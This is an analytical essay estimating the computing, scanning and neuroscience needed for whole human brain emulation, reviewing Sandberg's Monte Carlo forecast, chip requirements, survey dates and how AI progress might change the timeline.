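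Automation shifts work from people to computers, so it adds to research compute. Google's PATHFINDER software, which checks whether two fragments would make a plausible neuron if joined, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Reviewers of a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. An 80-fold reduction would still leave enough work to occupy nearly two million people for a year, so a human brain project would need software that also eliminates almost all of the remaining proofreading.

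### Learning how neurons change

A scan shows a brain at one moment, but an emulation also has to learn as the original would, over hours and days. Researchers would need many observations of how a neuron of a particular type, in a particular state, changes in response to particular inputs. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, they could get these from living cells or molecular simulations.

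The estimate for simulation starts from a 2025 model by Bartol and colleagues of about 1,000 molecules in a single spine on a neuron's branch. Simulating ten seconds of activity took about 2,400 hours on one processor core. Changes at a synapse take minutes or hours, so simulating them would multiply the computing time by 100 to 1,000. The model also covers only one chain of chemical reactions, and adding the others would multiply the time by perhaps another 10 to 100. One observation would then take roughly 10^6 to 10^8 core-hours.

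The essay converts this into 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP and supposes that 10,000 to a million observations might be enough, for a total of 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP. The conversion looks too high. If one core does 5 × 10^10 operations a second, a million core-hours come to about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the essay's 10^22. The corrected total would be about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

The table compares the items so far with a finished emulation that needs 10^16 FLOP/s.

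| Item | FLOP | Time on an exaflop machine | Equivalent running time of the finished emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a human scan, cheap method | 10^24 | 12 days | 3 years |
| Tracing a human scan, expensive method | 10^26 | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 variants (hypothetical) | 10^26 | 3 years | 320 years |
| Molecular simulation, as published | 10^26 to 10^30 | 3 to 32,000 years | 320 to 3 million years |
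| Molecular simulation, corrected | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^28 | 3 weeks to 630 years | 6 to 63,000 years |

The essay's estimate for running an emulation is 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, much more than 10^16. At those speeds, a year of running takes 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Tracing the scan by the low-compute method would then take less computing than six weeks of running the emulation. Molecular simulation would be the only item in the essay certain to take more than a year of running, provided its published figures are right.

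But molecular simulation is optional. Growing a neuron in a dish, stimulating it and examining its chemistry costs about $30 to $100, while one simulated observation costs $20,000 to $2 million by the essay's estimate. A simulation may be worth 10 to 100 experiments because it records every moment instead of only the end state. Even so, at present prices a sensible project would do most of this work in a laboratory and need much less computing for research.

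Nobody knows how many observations would be enough. Neuroscientists used about a hundred recordings to work out the classic rule relating a synapse's strength to the timing of spikes, but nobody has tried to learn every rule for even one type of neuron. If the rules depend heavily on context, the number of observations needed could exceed 100 million, and the experiments alone would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

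### Fitting

Fitting adjusts the numbers that neither the scan nor the general rules provide. Even a simple model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these adjustable parameters, according to Schons, and a detailed one can have millions. At 10,000 parameters per neuron, a mouse brain would have 7 × 10^11, about as many as the largest AI models of late 2025, and a human brain would have more than a thousand times as many.

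The obvious way to fit the model is to change one parameter, run the model again and see whether it matches the recordings better. Trying each parameter once would take 700 billion runs for the mouse. Newer simulation software avoids this with automatic differentiation, which works backwards from the mismatch between the model and the recordings to calculate how every parameter contributed to it. A rule of thumb in machine learning is that running a model forward and then doing the backward calculation takes about three times as much computing as the forward run alone. Zanichelli and colleagues count this software among the main advances since 2008.

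Suppose that fitting takes 100,000 rounds of adjustment, each based on ten seconds of brain activity. At three times the computing needed to run the model, this equals running it for 3 million seconds, or about five weeks. Fitting one model may not be a huge job, then, but it becomes one if the model is very detailed, or if researchers have to fit each of their 1,000 variants separately to compare them fairly. Fitting all the variants would take 30 times as much computing as the test runs in the hypothetical example.

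The backward calculation also needs a record of the forward run. A spiking model with 10^15 synapses and four bytes of changing state for each, updated every 0.1 milliseconds, would produce 4 × 10^20 bytes in ten seconds, a substantial fraction of the size of a human brain scan. Programmers can save a small part of the record and recalculate the rest as needed, which adds roughly the computing of one more forward run.

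Models fitted so far are much smaller. A 2020 model of the mouse visual cortex, described by Schons, has about 52,000 neurons. Its builders adjusted the connections until the firing matched recordings from living mice. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* describes the training of Randall O'Reilly's brain-inspired model of human vision. Training on about 1,000 eight-frame films took 512 linked processor nodes about 24 hours. If each node did 10^12 operations a second, training used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which an exaflop machine could do in less than a minute. O'Reilly's model learned to recognise objects and did not copy any individual's visual system, so it is a poor guide to how much computing fitting an emulation would need.

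More computing cannot make up for missing data. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that different settings of a model's parameters often fit recordings of a brain's ordinary activity equally well. Researchers then have to stimulate or silence particular neurons in a living animal to tell which settings are right. Schons considers this kind of data the central problem of brain emulation. In his view, 1980s hardware could already run simple models of a worm's neurons, but modellers lacked the data to set the models' parameters correctly. The best recordings still cover only about half of the worm's neurons, and only for a few minutes.

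If Schons is right, projects may never use as much computing as the argument implies, because they will run out of measurements to test their models against. Using less computing for this reason would not bring an emulation any closer.

### Failed attempts and long tests

Researchers at Harvard, the Janelia Research Campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish as it behaved, then scanned the same brain. Schons reports that they succeeded after hundreds of attempts, and that work on such combined datasets has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Most of the failures happened in the laboratory and took little computing. A human project could not afford hundreds of failed scans, but it would probably practise on mice. Scaled by brain volume, tracing a mouse brain takes about 1/2,400 as much computing as tracing a human one, so a hundred mouse scans would add only about 4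 × 10^22 FLOP.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a way to test the tracing software without real tissue. A program would grow artificial neurons, slice them into virtual sections and pass the images to the software. Researchers could then check its results against the wiring they already know.

Tests of behaviour are likely to need more computing than tests of tracing, because some errors appear slowly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that drugs and small genetic differences can alter mood, memory and personality while leaving a person coherent. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might likewise pass every test for an hour and drift into a different personality over several months. The only direct way to find such an error is to run the model for months of brain time. The tests also have to include sleep, when the brain consolidates memories, which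 makes them longer.

An efficient emulation might also come from a detailed one through distillation, in which a smaller program learns to imitate a larger one. The detailed model has to run to produce the examples. If a few seconds of activity were enough, this would take relatively little computing. But capturing how someone's beliefs and memories develop might require running the detailed model for months or years. Running a full compartment model of the human brain for one year, at about 10^21 FLOP/s, takes 3 × 10^28 FLOP, which would run the 10^16 FLOP/s emulation for about 100,000 years. Research compute most clearly exceeds running compute in this case, though somebody must already be able to run a working detailed emulation.

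### The comparison with machine learning

AI developers are used to spending far more computing on creating a program than on using it once. In a standard approximation, training a language model takes six FLOP for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Producing a token takes two FLOP per parameter. Consider a hypothetical model with 10^12 parameters, trained on 10^13 tokens:

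- training: 6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP
- one answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10^12 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^15 FLOP

Training the language model takes as much computing as generating 30 billion answers. An emulation runs continuously, so a fairer comparison is with one copy of the model producing 50 tokens a second all year. That copy uses about 3 × 10^21 FLOP a year, and training takes as much computing as running it for 19,000 years.

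The comparison makes it plausible that a program that needs little computing to run can need much more to develop, but training a model and developing an emulation would use computing for different purposes. Training starts with random parameters and has to create everything the model knows. A person has already done the equivalent learning by living, and the scan would recover most of the results. Copying a person's memories does not require simulating the childhood in which the person acquired them.

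A language model does much the same calculation in training as in use, but training takes a lot of computing because the model processes so much text. In the argument about emulation, much of the computing goes to test models that are more detailed than the finished one. A closer parallel would be the experiments an AI company runs to choose a design before it trains the final model, or a large model it trains only so that a smaller one can learn from it.

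AI developers can also measure success automatically, by checking how well the model predicts the next token in enormous amounts of text. Brain modellers have few recordings to check against and no agreed test of whether an emulation is faithful. AI training can process many passages of text at once on different chips, but a brain simulation has to calculate each moment before the next. Extra machines can test more variants of a brain model at once, but they do little to shorten a single test once communication between processors limits its speed.

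### Testing on smaller brains

The best reply is that researchers don't have to test their variants on a human brain. A mouse has about 0.1 per cent as many synapses as a person. If computing grows in proportion to the number of synapses, as Sandberg and Bostrom think likely for compartment models, tests on a mouse brain would need about 0.1 per cent of the computing in the hypothetical example. The table repeats this calculation for other animals, using Sandberg and Bostrom's figures.

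| Brain | Share of human synapses | FLOP for 1,000 variants | Time on an exaflop machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 10^26 | 3 years |
| Macaque | 14% | 1.4 × 10^25 | 5 months |
| Cat | 3% | 3 × 10^24 | 5 weeks |
| Rat | 0.26% | 2.6 × 10^23 | 3 days |
| Mouse | 0.1% | 10^23 | 28 hours |

The mouse tests would now use less computing than four months of running the finished human emulation. They would take two to four months instead of centuries, even if the program reached only 1 to 2 per cent of the machine's rated speed. For a fruit fly, the estimate is less than three minutes at full speed when scaled by neurons instead of synapses.

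The gold standard model is also more feasible for smaller circuits. Simulating a square millimetre of cortex with 300 million synapses would need about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s at the metabolome level, which tracks about a hundred chemicals in each small piece of a neuron. An exaflop machine could simulate a day of its activity in about three days, but would need nearly 30 years to simulate a day of a whole mouse brain's activity. Even the "highest possible resolution" would be well short of complete, since a model of every molecule in the square millimetre would need more than 10^36 FLOP/s.

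Zanichelli and colleagues also want researchers to work out in small animals which details matter, while other work develops the technology needed for mammals. They expect validated emulations of these animals to help guide and justify the large investments that mammalian projects require. Sandberg and Bostrom would also start with small brains. Once an automated process worked on those, the main remaining task would be to scale it up.

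Researchers could also save computing by stopping bad variants early. If faults appeared in 900 of the 1,000 variants within 100 simulated seconds, and only the other 100 ran for the full 10^5 seconds, the total computing would fall by about 90 per cent.

### Slower runs and separate cells

Another reply is that research models don't have to run as fast as a living brain. Running slowly helps a project with a small machine, but it doesn't reduce the amount of computation, and it makes long tests impractical. Digital Twin Brain ran 65 times slower than real time at best, so simulating a year of brain activity would have taken at least 65 years. Slow runs are enough to check a reflex or a few seconds of vision, but not to check whether a personality is stable.

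Fitting each type of cell separately saves much more. The human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron with distinct patterns of gene activity, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. A single neuron with 10,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments needs about 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Testing 1,000 variants of each of 1,000 types, for 10^5 seconds each, would take about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. An exaflop machine could do that in 20 minutes.

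Most differences between people probably lie in their wiring rather than in the rules their neurons follow, so a project could learn the rules once and reuse them for every later emulation. The essay makes this point about its own estimate. The computing per emulation would fall with each new one, as the cost of training an AI model is spread over its users.

But cells that behave correctly on their own may not do so together. A small error in how strongly one cell type inhibits another might be invisible in a single cell and still cause a network of billions to fall silent or have a seizure. Researchers would find many such errors in a mouse-sized network, but not those that depend on the human brain's size, long-distance connections or mixture of cells.

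### What only a human brain can test

Researchers cannot answer every question about human brains by studying small ones. Mice do not use language, and they live for only two or three years, so researchers cannot use them to test whether a model of memory stays accurate over decades. They might also miss an error that slightly changes a mouse's mood, while friends would notice a similar change in a person at once.

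Researchers also have less data on human brains than on mouse brains to use in place of computing. Schons estimates that they have individually recorded about 0 per cent of human neurons, compared with 2 per cent of mouse neurons. Researchers can alter a mouse's genes, stimulate its neurons and scan its brain afterwards, then do the same to another mouse. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before scanning it, to see whether the emulation remembers the training. A human volunteer's memories are much richer evidence, but a team could not repeat the scan if it found it had missed something important.

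These questions mostly concern the last few variants. If work on animals cut 1,000 possibilities to ten, and each needed four months of simulated human life at 10^18 FLOP/s, the tests would take about 10^26 FLOP, as much as the original example. Ten exaflop machines could run the tests in parallel, but at the speed of a living brain they would still take four months. Schons expects the first human models to combine data from many people rather than copy one person. In that case, tests of whether a copy keeps an individual's memories and personality would come later and add to the total.

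## How far does available computing decide when an emulation arrives?

More computing brings an emulation closer only if scanning and neuroscience are not delaying it. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimated how often computing, scanning or neuroscience would be the last obstacle. A Monte Carlo model picks its uncertain inputs at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to show how often each result occurs.

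### Sandberg's four conditions

In Sandberg's model, an emulation arrives once four things exist: enough computing power to simulate the brain at the necessary level of detail, a project that can pay for it, a way to scan a whole human brain at that level, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model that runs. In each scenario, the program draws:

- **The level of detail**, from a bell curve centred on the electrophysiology level, so about two-thirds of scenarios fall within one level of it. The level determines the FLOP/s, using the estimates from 2008.
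- **The computing budget**, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
- **The future price of computing**, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past prices. Performance per dollar grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off.
- **The scanning date.** Serious work starts at some point within 30 years and takes about ten years, give or take ten.
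- **The neuroscience date**, which has the same starting point but a much wider spread (a standard deviation of 30 years), because Sandberg saw no good way to estimate how hard the problem is.

Computing is ready when the budget can buy the required FLOP/s, and the emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios with a target of one emulation running at the speed of a living brain. A slower emulation could arrive sooner.

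### Results

The main version uses price data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Sandberg also tried an older data set by the economist William Nordhaus and a version in which growth never levels off.

| | Main version | Nordhaus prices | Endless exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of the dates | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 | 2101 to 2129 |
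| Arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | Not given |
| Computing is last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
| Neuroscience is last | 35% | 51% | Not given |
| Scanning is last | 8% | 17% | Not given |
| Computing never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% | Never happens |

Endless growth gives the latest dates because a single exponential curve follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

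The medians leave out the scenarios in which computing never becomes good enough. In the main version the median is 2064, but an emulation exists by then in only 40 per cent of all scenarios. Nordhaus's older price data give an earlier median, 2059, but make an emulation less likely overall. One exists by that year in about 25 per cent of all scenarios, and in just over half none ever arrives.

The shares for the last obstacle must also cover only the successful scenarios, since with Nordhaus's prices computing arrives last in 32 per cent but never arrives in 51 per cent. If the failures are included, computing arrives last or never in about 65 per cent of all scenarios in the main version and 67 per cent with Nordhaus's prices, so the choice of price data matters much less than it appears to in the table.

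Sandberg says the predictions need "a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines his own guesses. Running 100,000 scenarios doesn't make the guesses any better. He also assumes that the problem of interpreting a scan can be solved, because he could not estimate the probability that it can't.

### A possible mistake in the units

Sandberg writes that an emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which he equates roughly with a model that includes the brain's proteins. That is 10^33 operations a second, whereas the 2008 estimate for proteins is 10^26 FLOP/s. The unit may only be mislabelled, but the results suggest that the main version really did require about a million times too much computing.

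In a typical scenario, an emulation needs 10^22 FLOP/s and the budget is $30 million, so computing has to reach about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per dollar. That is 8.2 tenfold increases above Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 figure for commodity computing per dollar. If exponential growth reaches that level in 2115, each tenfold increase takes 13 years, compared with the 7.7 years they measured. If the emulation needs a million times more computing and growth still reaches the required level in 2115, there are 14.2 tenfold increases of 7.6 years each, which almost exactly matches the measured pace.

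The version with Nordhaus's prices doesn't seem to have this problem. Its median scenario levels off near 6.4 × 10^14 operations a second per dollar, about twice what the typical scenario needs. The spread around that median is so wide that roughly half of the scenarios should fail, which is consistent with the 51 per cent that do.

The paper doesn't include the program, so this is an inference. If it is right, the main version puts the hardware's arrival decades too late, and the version with Nordhaus's prices is the better guide. In that version's successful scenarios, neuroscience is most often the last obstacle.

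### Adding the computing for research

Sandberg's model includes only the computing power needed to run a finished emulation. If the research needs a machine a thousand times as powerful as the one that runs the emulation, computing power per dollar has to grow tenfold three more times. That delays the hardware date by about 11 years if each tenfold increase takes 3.7 years, or 19 years if it takes 6.4.

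An 11-year delay in computing might delay the emulation by less than 11 years. If the computing to run it would otherwise have been ready 15 years before the neuroscience, the emulation would not be delayed at all. A richer project could also make up for the delay by buying more computing, since the largest budget in the model is a thousand times the smallest. Alternatively, a project could spread the same work over more years on a smaller machine.

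The research needs computing before the neuroscience is finished, because much of the work is testing which details of the brain matter for an emulation. In Sandberg's model, a shortage of computing for those tests would appear as slow neuroscience. The 35 per cent of scenarios in which neuroscience is finished last may therefore include some in which more computing would have brought an emulation sooner.

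### When knowledge arrives last

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered a world where computing is plentiful but no one knows how to use it. They were responding to an argument by Moravec and others that hardware more powerful than a brain will be cheap within a few decades, that the software will probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore arrive before 2060.

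The second step is the weak one, according to Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved to match. He suggested that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that people have to do one after another, so ten thousand researchers probably can't achieve in one year what a thousand would in ten.

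This is now outdated as evidence about AI, because larger computers have since improved AI programs a great deal. The argument about experiments applies better to brain emulation. A neuroscientist has to wait for cells to grow and animals to learn, and can't design the next experiment until the last one is finished.

If software is the last obstacle, hardware will keep improving until the software is ready, creating what Sandberg calls a hardware overhang. An emulation that arrives as soon as anyone can afford the computing will be a single copy running at about the speed of a living brain. If the neuroscience arrives ten years later, and computing per dollar grows by 49 per cent a year in the meantime, the recent rate for AI chips, the same budget would run about 54 copies. After 20 years it would run about 2,900.

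In Sandberg's model, the size of the overhang depends on which technology comes last. When computing comes last, $1 million buys between 0.001 and 1 emulations. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, it buys up to about a thousand in the most typical scenarios and billions in the extreme ones. Sandberg doubted that anyone should take the extreme scenarios seriously.

How much warning people would get also depends on whether computing or neuroscience is ready last. If it is computing, researchers will have working emulations of smaller animals years before they have enough computing power for a human one. The breakthrough could come suddenly if neuroscience is last, after a long period of little apparent progress.

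If far more computing power is available than one emulation needs, many copies are more likely than very fast ones. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts an emulation's maximum speed at about five times that of a living brain. At ten times the speed of a living brain, the processors would have 10 microseconds to compute each 0.1-millisecond step of brain time, but updating the neurons alone would take 11 microseconds.

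### Scanning a human brain

In 2014 Sandberg thought scanning was the least likely of the three to come last, because it is mostly engineering. Recent assessments broadly agree, but scanning a human brain would still be a very large job. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that it would take about 190,000 microscope-years with electron microscopes, and about 900,000 with the best current method of expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue before imaging it.

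The essay's preferred figure is only 16,000 microscope-years, or 16,000 microscopes running for one year. This assumes that engineers can combine the expansion method with a type of microscope that works 56 times as fast. Nobody has demonstrated that combination, and the microscope's resolution is not yet good enough to trace every neuron in a piece of tissue.

The estimate also depends on how many kinds of molecule the scan has to identify. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but not which receptors it has. Expansion microscopy can label four to six kinds of molecule in one pass, and scanning time rises in proportion to the number of passes. Schons says an accurate model might need hundreds of labels. Using 100 would take 17 to 25 passes, which would raise the estimate from 16,000 microscope-years to between 270,000 and 400,000.

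Projects under way are much smaller. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to be equipped to scan a whole one by 2033. Schons is more hopeful and thinks recent advances make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Sandberg's model assumes that serious work towards scanning a whole human brain begins at a random time between 2014 and 2044. Nobody has begun yet, so the average of the possible starting dates has moved from 2029 to about 2035.

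### Turning scans into working models

The larger gap is in recordings of what neurons do. Schons and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, both name a lack of experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

Schons gives figures for comparing progress in neural recording with progress in computing. The best optical methods measure a million cells about 20 times a second, or 2 × 10^7 measurements a second. Measuring every neuron 200 times a second would take 1.4 × 10^10 measurements a second for a mouse and 1.7 × 10^13 for a human.

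*State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. Zanichelli and colleagues report faster growth since 2008, about a hundredfold in 17 years.

| | Increase still needed | At the pace since 2008 | At the pace since the 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 700 times | 24 years | 41 years |
| Human | 860,000 times | 50 years | 85 years |

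At these rates, recording capacity takes 8.5 to 14 years to grow tenfold, while the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has recently taken about 5.8 years. The extrapolation is rough, and it may be too optimistic for humans because light doesn't penetrate far into a large brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

Schons doesn't expect anyone to record a whole human brain this way. He hopes that researchers will learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, which they can observe in dead tissue. Whether this inference will work is probably the most important uncertainty in the forecasts. If it does, a human project can skip most of the recording, but otherwise the project will lack data that even decades of faster computers won't supply.

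Learning raises a similar problem. Neuroscientists have good equations for what a neuron does over a few seconds, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats the rules for how it changes over hours and days as the critical uncertainty. To observe those changes directly, researchers would have to follow individual synapses in a living brain, but the methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue.

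### How many chips would one emulation need?

The essay also estimates that one emulation running at the speed of a living brain would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. It starts from the more complex of Zanichelli and colleagues' two models, which needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s if the computer updates every synapse at every step. Synapses account for 98 per cent of that. The essay doubles the figure to allow for learning, then reduces it to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s by updating synapses only when spikes arrive and using 16-bit numbers.

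At that point, memory determines the number of chips. The synapses take up 3 to 5 petabytes, and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Storing 3.5 petabytes takes about 44,000 chips, close to the top of the range. The central figure of 20,000 and the low figure of 10,000 also assume that the project can delete the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a realistic brain model. Deleting them is risky when copying a particular person, because some of that person's memories may depend on weak synapses. If the project keeps them, the estimate is about 40,000 chips.

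The assumed efficiency is also optimistic. In the central case, the emulation needs about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s from chips with a combined rated speed of 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. The essay excludes the H100's circuits for matrix arithmetic, which suit brain models badly. The emulation would have to use 23 per cent of the rated speed, but the largest brain simulations have managed 1 to 2 per cent. At that efficiency, one emulation would take 230,000 to 460,000 chips. This range may be somewhat too high, because the essay already allows for some lost speed in processing the synapses, but an estimate based on memory traffic in the Digital Twin Brain simulation gave a similar number, 570,000.

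The Colossus 2 data centre has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, which is enough for even the higher figures, so it could probably run a human emulation of this kind if anyone knew how to build one. If an emulation has to model thousands of compartments in each neuron, or the chemistry inside them, existing hardware is not enough, and computing power could still be the last requirement to be met.

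### Current forecasts

In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists on when emulation would be feasible for three species (*What are memories made of?*, 2025). The table compares the neuroscientists' answer for humans with other forecasts.

| Forecast | Human emulation | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, main version | 2064 | Median, if it ever arrives |
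| Sandberg, Nordhaus prices | 2059 | Median, if it ever arrives |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | About 2125 | Median answer |
| Schons | Late 2040s | Optimistic, could be 20 to 50 years later |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | Mid-2040s at the earliest | Without advanced AI |
| Allen Institute | A few decades away | No date given |

The last three forecasts are not independent. Schons led the project behind the 2025 report, one of the report's authors works at the Allen Institute, and the essay relies mainly on the report and quotes Schons for its date. The essay gives that date as the "mid-2040s", but in the quoted passage Schons says "late 2040s" and makes the date conditional on first emulating a brain of under a million neurons.

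Schons gives a date for emulating a generic human brain but not for copying a particular person, which would come later. The essay also says that he seems to have in mind a model whose synapses never change, which could simulate only a few seconds of activity. That looks like a misreading, because Schons lists changes in wiring among the requirements for any viable emulation.

The neuroscientists' median dates for the other two species were about 2045 for the roundworm and 2065 for the mouse. Computing can't explain these dates, since hardware from the 1980s could run simple models of a worm's neurons. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If AI chip prices kept falling at their recent rate, computing would make up that difference in about 18 years, but the respondents expected the step from mouse to human to take 60.

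The survey's respondents are also much more cautious than people close to the 2025 report. The Allen Institute says that scientists expect emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly in three to eight years, which would put a fly before the survey's date for a worm. Respondents may have had a stricter standard in mind. Only about 8 per cent of those invited answered, and the survey was mostly about memory, so many respondents had probably not studied the engineering. But they also had less reason to be hopeful about brain emulation than those who wrote the report.

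Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked how likely it was that an emulation could in theory be made from the structure of a well-preserved brain, and the median answer was about 40 per cent. Sandberg's model assumes that a scan can contain enough information, so anyone who shares the respondents' doubts should lower all of its probabilities considerably.

### How AI progress might change the date

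AI is already speeding up some of the work, such as tracing neurons through images. Schons doubts that these gains will multiply, because the research has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling living or dead tissue. If AI made half of a 20-year programme instantaneous, the other half would still take ten years.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers a more extreme case, in which AI can do all the intellectual work better than people can. The remaining steps are then mostly physical:

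- Learning the rules by which neurons behave and change would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of cells needs one to three months to mature.
- Scanning, emulating and checking at least one mouse would take 2 to 4 months.
- Scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

Together these come to 7 to 20 months if nothing overlaps. The essay gives about six months as a very optimistic minimum and more than a year as more likely, though its summary refers to several years.

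Even 20 months seems short. The human scan would take 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing it in two to four months would need 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes, and manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable ones a year. Someone would also have to check that the emulation stays sane and keeps its character. If the emulation runs at five times the speed of a living brain, testing it over one year of its life takes more than ten weeks, and the test has to start again if the project finds a fault.

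The author expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. If that happens and a human emulation project then takes one to three years, one could exist in the 2030s, well before the date the author gives for a world without such AI. But someone would still have to be willing to spend about $10 billion on it. At the essay's central estimate of $40,000 an hour, an emulation working at one to five times human speed would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a well-paid person for the same work. AI able to build an emulation could probably do most of that work far more cheaply, which would remove one of the main commercial reasons to build one.
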